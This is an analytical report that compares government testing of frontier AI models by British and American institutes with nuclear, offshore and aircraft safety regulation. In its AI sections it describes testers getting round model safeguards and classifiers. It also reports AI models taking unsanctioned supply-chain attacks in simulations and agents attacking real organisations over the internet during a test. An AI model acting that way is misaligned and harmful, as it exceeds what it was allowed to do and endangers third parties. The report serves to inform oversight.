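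The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

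The table also draws on Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million; the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026 | $10 million |
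| Leadership | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director, who also runs the centre's parent institute |
| Published findings | Reports on selected models | None since the centre stopped publishing in 2026 |
| Current name | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until 2025) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

In a typical test, the developer gives the institute an early version of a model, sometimes with its refusals switched off. The testers measure what the model can do, or try to get round its safeguards, and send their findings privately to the developer. The developer decides whether to act on them, and may summarise the work in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The institute may publish its own report, but it can't make the developer delay the release while the two sides discuss the findings.

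Outsiders see only part of the institute's testing. When an MP asked which companies had given the institute their latest models before release, the minister replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

### Weaknesses found and safeguards repaired

The claim that an institute "influenced" a developer may mean only that testers found a weakness, which the developer left alone. It may also mean that the developer repaired a safeguard, or that it changed a threshold, which would affect every later model. There is good evidence that developers have repaired safeguards.

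*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI staff found two security flaws that OpenAI had believed were harmless because of its other defences. They combined the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

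The British testers tested the same product and GPT-5 for ways round the safeguards against biological misuse. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, its policies and its classifiers.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers found a general method of disguising harmful conversations so that the company's classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that method.

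Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and benefit from looking cooperative. But they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products, and their descriptions of the repairs are specific enough to be credible.

An institute may also be unable to check a developer's fix. In 2026, the British institute tested the safeguards against malicious cyber use in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In about six hours of expert work, its testers developed a method that got harmful answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it sent had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. A regulator might have required OpenAI to send a working version before the launch.

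### The tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The British institute's best-known report, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, measured the model's abilities, not its safeguards. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A harder test, The Last Ones, requires a model to break into a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

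Anthropic decided to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations before the institute published its report, so the report can't have caused that decision, although private findings might have contributed. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access served to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He didn't claim that Anthropic had changed anything as a result.

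Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work after it published its Mythos evaluation (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

The case of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions for the launch on 3 September. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before the launch. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets it had not been asked to attack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates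 as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Their result is therefore evidence of what the model tends to do without those classifiers, and doesn't show that the safeguards in the version customers used were too weak.

OpenAI made one relevant change between the launch and the institute's report. On 9 September it revised the system card to expand on the limits of its own alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). The admission is useful, but it changed only the description of the tests, and the institute may not have influenced it.

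### Whether an institute has changed a threshold

In these cases, the developers repaired safeguards, with no documented change to their thresholds. An institute may have privately persuaded a company to change a threshold, since developers consult outsiders and rarely say whose advice they took. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026, for instance, it said only that the new wording tracked the danger better.

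Repairs are easier to obtain than changes to thresholds because a tester who gets round a filter can show the company exactly what happened, and fixing it usually takes little work. A threshold depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept, which no test can settle, and a lower threshold may delay every future release.

An institute is more likely to affect the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI weighs several kinds of evidence in that decision, and it could not easily leave out a government's finding that a model can complete a network attack.

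The hypothetical developer that rewrote its biological threshold might face some pressure of this kind. The institute could test the new model with its refusals switched off, find that it gives novices substantial help with known agents, and tell the developer that its new threshold does not cover this. The developer could still release the model. If the institute published its finding, customers and regulators elsewhere would learn of the danger, and the European Commission could treat it as a reason to investigate. But a developer that expected such a report could withhold its next model from the institute.

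### The American request to withhold models

The British institute's access proved easy to lose in September 2026, when Anthropic didn't give it Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

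Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). By 12 October the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Infosecurity Magazine).

A delay of 17 days can matter because an institute that wants a safeguard repaired before a launch may have only a few weeks to find the fault. Its access now depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies. The White House only made a request, but it made it to a company whose models the same administration had forced offline in June.

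The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer for testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The institute had, however, tested Astra that same month. De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" still let the institute test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

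### The American centre under the White House

The American centre has kept its agreements but lost much of its independence. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Associated Press reports that the centre hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

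Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. If the centre publishes nothing, a developer can ignore a warning without the public learning of it.

Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Its influence over developers may grow, because a company will take a warning more seriously from people who can talk to the officials in charge of export controls. This authority would be rather opaque. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Developers who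 don't know what officials consider too dangerous can't set their thresholds accordingly.

### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gives testers deeper access than a law would. A developer that shows a weakness to the British institute gets free help fixing it. If it showed the same weakness to a body that could fine it, its lawyers would want to review every document first.

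The 2025 tests support this. OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and a model with the refusals removed, and let them read its safety monitor's reasoning. Anthropic shared internal data on how its classifiers scored each conversation. The European Commission, by contrast, was still meeting with Anthropic about Mythos in May, a month after the British institute published its results.

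That comparison is slightly unfair, because the Commission had no power to compel access until August. It can now demand equally deep access, but nobody yet knows how well it will use that power. A law can also leave room for cooperation, as the AI Office's private dialogues show. The defence is stronger as an argument for keeping the testers separate from whoever imposes the fines.

Deep access also carries risks. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had attacked real people and organisations over the internet. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the test's 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It has since tightened its security, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to give any outside tester a model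 without safeguards, and a law wouldn't remove the danger.

Parliament has also had trouble getting access to the institute. In September a Commons committee complained that it had waited almost two months for an answer to its July request for a meeting, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament.

### Proposals for a British law

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). In July 2025 a minister told an MP that the government would bring forward AI legislation (Parallel Parliament). But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

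A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but his concrete plans were narrower. He proposed amending a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

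In November the Commons committee responsible for business and science went much further. It had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release.

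Under this plan, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting limits. Developers could keep their own thresholds but could no longer rely on them if ministers had set a stricter limit. The plan would also partly protect the institute's relationships with developers, since its staff wouldn't impose penalties, but developers would know that what they showed the institute might reach the regulator.

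In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the end of November, the institute's directors wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that developers should be transparent and that independent experts should oversee them. But he presented these as principles for a G20 agreement in November 2027, and he has not announced a British bill to enforce them.

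A law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would have limits too. Most developers would probably accept it to keep their British customers, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the law might not have given the institute access to that model.

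## Nuclear plants and offshore installations: limits the regulator must accept first

The operator of a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform proposes many of its own safety limits, much as an AI developer does, but it can't start operating until a regulator has accepted them. Regulators in both industries have had this power for decades. They have sometimes imposed stricter limits than the operator wanted, and sometimes approved documents they had barely examined.

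### Limits in an American nuclear licence

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant in the United States must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report, which covers possible accidents and how the plant would respond. The company uses this analysis to derive "technical specifications", a list of operating limits and requirements, and summarises its reasons for them. Under the federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR), the NRC may add its own specifications before writing the whole list into the licence.

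Some specifications are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it without the NRC's permission. Automatic protection has to activate before the reactor reaches a safety limit. Other specifications set the minimum performance of equipment. If a pump falls below its minimum, for example, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow the remedial steps that the specifications allow.

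The applicant can't leave out an inconvenient subject, because the regulation requires a limit on equipment performance or operating conditions for anything that meets any of four criteria. One criterion covers the starting assumptions of certain accident analyses. Another covers equipment that operating experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant to public safety.

The operator must obtain a licence amendment before changing a specification. Florida Power & Light wanted to move two reactors at Turkey Point to a 24-month fuel cycle with a new type of fuel, which meant testing some equipment every 24 months instead of every 18. It applied in November 2023, supplemented the application four times and received its amendments in February 2025, according to the NRC's *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating, Unit Nos. 3 and 4* (2025). The NRC had to find "reasonable assurance" that the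 change wouldn't endanger the public.

Outsiders can ask for a hearing on an amendment. New procedural rules generally put contested amendments on a 12-month schedule in cases announced from 3 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

### Changes the operator can make alone

Plants change constantly, and the NRC couldn't review every new valve. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets an operator alter its plant or procedures without asking, provided that the change doesn't affect the technical specifications and would not cause any of the following:

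- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction that the safety analysis covers
- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either
- a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result
- a breach or alteration of a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactivity
- a departure from the calculation methods in the safety analysis

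The last item stops an operator from meeting a limit just by changing how it calculates the result. The operator may adjust a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose.

The operator must record why a change doesn't need an amendment and report its changes to the NRC at least every two years. The Federal Register (1999) describes the original test, under which a change needed an amendment if it raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC replaced that test partly because even a trivial increase in risk could count.

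Because the operator applies the test itself, the NRC may discover a mistake only after the change has caused trouble. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, after concluding that the new design didn't need prior approval under this rule. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing weaknesses in the company's evaluation, although an amendment review might not have caught the design fault.

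### From a temperature ceiling to a daily limit

Nuclear fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the tubes heat up even after the reactor shuts down. eCFR's *§ 50.46 Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water* requires the emergency cooling system to keep the calculated temperature of the cladding at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The NRC set that limit, and the operator can't raise it.

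An operator can't use this ceiling to run the plant from day to day, because the cladding would get that hot only in an accident. It needs a limit on something it can control in normal operation, such as the heat that each foot of fuel rod gives off, measured in kilowatts. The more heat a rod is producing before a pipe breaks, the hotter its cladding will get afterwards.

The operator finds the limit by simulating pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, with the fuel running at the proposed maximum. At the Vermont Yankee plant, the specified maximum for most types of fuel was 13.4 kilowatts per foot, according to NRC records, and the operator used that figure in its accident analysis.

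The temperatures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose that at 13.4 kilowatts per foot the worst break heats the cladding to 2,110 °F, which is 90 degrees below the ceiling. The operator wants more power and calculates that 14 kilowatts per foot would heat the cladding to 2,180 °F. The higher limit would still satisfy the rule, but the operator can't adopt it until the NRC amends the licence. At 14.5 kilowatts per foot the calculation gives 2,230 °F, so the operator must choose a lower limit, improve the cooling system, or persuade the NRC to accept a more realistic calculation.

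| Part of the arrangement | In this example | Who proposes it | How the operator can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cladding temperature | 2,200 °F | The NRC | It can't, unless the NRC grants an exemption or changes the rule |
| Method of calculation | A computer model of pipe breaks | The operator or its fuel supplier | With NRC approval, unless the results stay conservative or essentially the same |
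| Maximum heat from the fuel | 13.4 kilowatts per foot | The operator | By licence amendment |
| Other equipment and procedures | Pumps, valves, instructions to staff | The operator | Alone, if the change passes the test in § 50.59 |

Many plants now keep limits like the third one in a separate report for each load of fuel. Turkey Point's licence, for instance, requires the operator to calculate its core limits with methods that the NRC has approved, and to send the agency each new report. The operator can change these limits without a licence amendment, but it can't use a method that the NRC hasn't approved.

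If changes to the model and errors in it shift the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F in total, the regulation also requires the operator to tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Each shift counts toward the total regardless of direction, so an error that adds 30 degrees and a correction that removes 25 count as 55.

The regulator has overridden an operator's limits under this rule. In December 1974 its staff reviewed the emergency cooling of the Monticello plant in Minnesota and decided the operator's proposed changes weren't enough. According to NRC records, they required a further change to the plant's heat limit so that the plant would meet the criteria.

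*Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that the 2,200 °F ceiling is a stand-in for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can still cool. Regulators based the ceiling on 1973 experiments with fresh cladding, and a later NRC research report acknowledged that nobody had validated it for cladding that had spent time in a reactor. A fixed limit is easy to enforce, but it can remain in place for decades after scientists begin to doubt it.

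### British operating rules, and a looser American system

British regulators have more discretion over which limits they approve. Under condition 23 of the standard nuclear site licence, the operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and identify the necessary limits, called "operating rules". The operator must comply with all of these rules but submits them for approval only where the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks. Once the Office has approved a rule, the operator can't alter it without the Office's consent. British inspectors can therefore concentrate on the limits that matter most, but the arrangement depends more on their choosing well than the American one, in which all technical specifications are part of the licence.

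The American system may soon become looser too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change has only a minimal effect (*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*). Operators with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models could also change methods without the NRC review now required. Applicants could propose alternatives to fixed criteria, which might include limits like the one on cladding temperature.

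The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). His criticism has some merit for limits based on old experiments. But if the NRC mainly reviews an operator's process for checking its models, it will have fewer chances to notice that a particular model is wrong.

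### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump failed. The night shift started the first pump without knowing the valve was missing, and gas condensate leaked out and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline while Piper Alpha burned. Then the fire burst a large gas pipe. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Many died of smoke inhalation in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for helicopters that couldn't land.

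The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. His report of November 1990 criticised the platform's operator, Occidental, for a slack permit system and poor preparation for a major fire. It also harshly criticised the Department of Energy, whose inspectors had visited the platform a few weeks earlier and found little wrong. The department both promoted oil production and regulated safety, and it mostly checked platforms against detailed technical rules.

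Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no role in promoting oil. Regulations made in 1992 required every operator to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its installation is safe enough, and made it illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that the HSE had accepted. Existing platforms had until November 1995 to comply. The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and 2015 but kept the requirement for acceptance.

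A safety case must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and describe how the operator controls them. It must also show that the company's management system is adequate. Cullen's inquiry led to requirements for a temporary refuge, where workers can survive a fire until they can escape. The operator proposes how long the refuge must last, based on its own plans for fighting the fire and getting people off. HSE guidance set a maximum frequency of about once in 1,000 years for accidents that would make the refuge unusable before that time is up. As with nuclear fuel, the operator worked out what the regulator's limit meant for its own installation.

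### What acceptance certifies

When the HSE accepts a safety case, it concludes that the measures described are likely to meet the law's requirements if the operator carries them out. It doesn't certify that the platform is safe. The HSE reviews the adequacy of the safety case before operation begins, and inspectors later visit the platform to check that the operator is adhering to it. Departing from the safety case is normally an offence.

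The operator must review its safety case thoroughly at least every five years. It needs the HSE's acceptance before making a material change, so it can't weaken an important safeguard and notify the regulator later. But the operator first judges whether a change is material, and it could wrongly decide that it doesn't need acceptance, a risk similar to the one at San Onofre. The HSE can also direct an operator to revise its safety case even if the operator sees no need.

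The HSE judges the case mainly by whether the operator has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from British workplace law, and the courts explained it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. An employer must adopt a safety measure even if its cost is slightly higher than its benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a platform has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 50 people, and a new fire wall would halve that chance for the platform's remaining 20 years. On average, the wall would save half a life (50 deaths × 0.0005 a year × 20 years). If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. The operator must clearly build the wall if it costs £900,000, and probably if it costs £3 million. It could refuse to spend £50 million. The HSE hasn't fixed the ratio of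 cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate, so inspectors and operators can argue about the cases in between.

The HSE also publishes outer limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a one-in-1,000 chance of death each year is about the most that any substantial group of workers should face, and that a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator has to show that the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An operator that met the upper limit but ignored a cheap improvement would not satisfy this requirement.

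The weak point in the calculation is the estimated chance of fire. If the operator put it at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the wall's calculated benefit would fall from £1 million to £100,000. A regulator therefore has to be able to challenge the estimate if it wants to dispute the operator's conclusion.

### How Australia questions a safety case

Australia adopted a similar system. Its regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has 90 days to decide on a new safety case and 30 days to decide on a revised one, though it can set a longer timetable if necessary. A team of specialists examines selected subjects in depth and can demand further information in writing.

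If NOPSEMA isn't satisfied with a case, it tells the operator why and lets the operator revise and resubmit it. If the new version is still inadequate, NOPSEMA must reject it, and the operator can't go ahead with the activity. NOPSEMA can also accept a case for only one stage of the work or attach conditions. A count of final rejections would understate NOPSEMA's influence, because an operator can respond to critical questions by strengthening its safeguards and get the second version accepted.

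Courts can check whether NOPSEMA had good enough grounds for accepting a submission. In 2022 the Federal Court set aside NOPSEMA's acceptance of a drilling environment plan from the company Santos, after a Tiwi Islander argued that Santos hadn't consulted his community as the law required. The case concerned environmental rules, which have their own test, but it showed that a regulator's statement that it is satisfied isn't enough to make an acceptance lawful.

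In August 2009 a well at Australia's Montara oil field blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. The safety regulator of the time had no authority over the integrity of wells. That was the job of a Northern Territory department, which had approved the operator's drilling plans. The official inquiry described the department's approach as a "tick and flick" exercise, meaning that it approved plans too easily. The government then made the national regulator responsible for wells too.

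### Whether prior acceptance makes operations safer

No installation in British waters has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. That is encouraging, but such disasters are so rare that a few decades without one are only weak evidence that safety cases work. Companies also redesigned platforms, moved shut-off valves and improved training after the fire, and they might have done some of this without safety cases.

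Comparisons between countries are also suggestive. The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that the death rate per hour worked offshore from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. At the time, American regulators relied mostly on detailed technical rules. But the European figure includes Norway, which doesn't use the British form of acceptance, and many offshore deaths come from falls and dropped loads rather than the major accidents that safety cases address.

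An installation could also have a good safety case and poor maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 British installations, about 40% of the total, and found that many companies were neglecting equipment their safety cases relied on. A refuge with leaking doors, for example, won't last for the time stated in the safety case. The HSE discovered the neglect by inspecting the equipment and couldn't have found it by rereading the safety cases.

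A regulator may also hesitate to use its power. In 2001 NRC staff worried that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had cracks, and prepared an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The operator wanted to wait until March, and the NRC agreed to let it wait until February. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had given considerable weight to what an early shutdown would cost the operator.

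### Safety cases written to persuade

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, harshly criticised that safety case. It found that the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe already. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, fuel leaking close to a very hot air duct.

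Haddon-Cave thought safety cases in general had become too long, too bureaucratic and too remote from the people who ran the equipment. Consultants often wrote them, and customers signed them off because they looked thorough.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method is partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause an accident. She also complained that supporters of safety cases had little evidence that they worked better than other methods. Leveson has praised SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which demands physical evidence and frequent audits. The navy hasn't lost a certified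 submarine since the programme began in 1963.

Defenders of safety cases can reasonably reply that no independent regulator had to accept the Nimrod safety case, because the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and approved the document. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but call the documents "risk cases", make them shorter and have the people who use the equipment help to write them. He also recommended an independent military aviation regulator, which the government set up in 2010.

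Leveson's objection is harder to answer because it applies to any author with an interest in the outcome. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on methods for safety cases, have proposed that a safety case should record the strongest reasons to doubt each claim and explain how its authors dealt with them. This should help an honest author, but one who is determined to get approval will pick doubts that are easy to dismiss.

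The regulator's own specialists are therefore a better protection, since their job is to look for what the operator has missed. But they need enough time and knowledge to do more than check that the document has all its chapters. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, made this point in 2011 when she argued against bringing safety cases to the United States. She thought American offshore regulators had too few experts to challenge the oil companies, and that keeping the documents confidential would stop workers and the public from challenging them instead.

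Detailed rules don't avoid the problem either, because an operator can satisfy a checklist without thinking about its own risks, as inspections before Piper Alpha had shown. It seems best for the regulator to fix a few outer limits and require the operator to justify everything below them to a sceptical reader. The limit on fuel heat works roughly this way.

### Data, measures, staff and money

Nuclear and offshore regulators can question an operator's figures because they have decades of operating data. American plants must report events such as a breached safety limit, so the NRC knows how often pumps and valves fail. The HSE has collected reports of oil and gas leaks on British platforms since the early 1990s. If an operator claims a certain leak will happen once in 10,000 years, an inspector can compare the claim with the record of leaks from similar equipment.

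Both industries also have agreed measures of danger. A nuclear operator and the NRC may disagree about a calculation of the cladding temperature or the yearly chance of core damage, but both accept those measures. The HSE and oil companies both use the yearly chance that a worker will die. These measures took years of research and argument to establish, and the cladding tests show that some still need work, but they at least let regulators and companies describe their disagreements in the same terms.

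Reviewing limits takes many specialists. The NRC has engineers who can check an operator's models and inspectors who work full-time at the plants. Operators pay for most of this. An American reactor owes the NRC roughly $5 million a year in fees, the HSE charges offshore operators for its work, and NOPSEMA is funded by industry levies. Because the law requires these payments, an operator can't dismiss a regulator for asking awkward questions, though it could dismiss a consultant for doing so.

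Fees don't guarantee that the specialists will stay. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". The NRC would still have the legal power to reject an operator's limit, but it would have fewer people able to judge when to use that power.

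## Aircraft certification: when the regulator leaves the judgement to the manufacturer

An airliner needs a regulator's approval before it can carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of that design. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control function that the agency had badly misunderstood pushed their noses down.

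### How a manufacturer shows that a design is safe

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which regulations apply to the design. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the design meets each one, for example by calculation, simulation or test flights. If a feature is new or the two sides disagree, they record their negotiation in an "issue paper", and they must close every issue paper before the FAA grants the certificate.

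The manufacturer lists the ways each function of the aircraft's systems could fail, including by activating when it shouldn't. It rates each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The table gives the scale from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (approximate) |
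|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

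The rating also affects how the manufacturer must design and analyse the system. The manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure. For a catastrophic failure, it must ensure that no single fault can cause it, however unlikely that fault is. A function that could destroy the aircraft if one sensor failed would therefore need a second sensor or some other protection. If the manufacturer rates the same failure as major, it may be able to rely on one sensor.

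The FAA sets the scale, and the manufacturer proposes where each failure belongs on it. An AI developer makes a similar judgment when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but the FAA can reject the manufacturer's proposal.

### Manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA

Congress lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to qualified people in the private sector. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, employees paid by Boeing decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design comply with the regulations.

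The most detailed account of how this worked for the MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. These engineers had to check the work the FAA had kept and supervise the work it had delegated.

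The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and later delegated more of them to the unit. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. An employee with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit before involving FAA experts.

### How MCAS grew

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing first wanted it for tight turns at high speed, where the 737 MAX might otherwise not have met the FAA's handling requirements.

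During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit on how far each activation could move it from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

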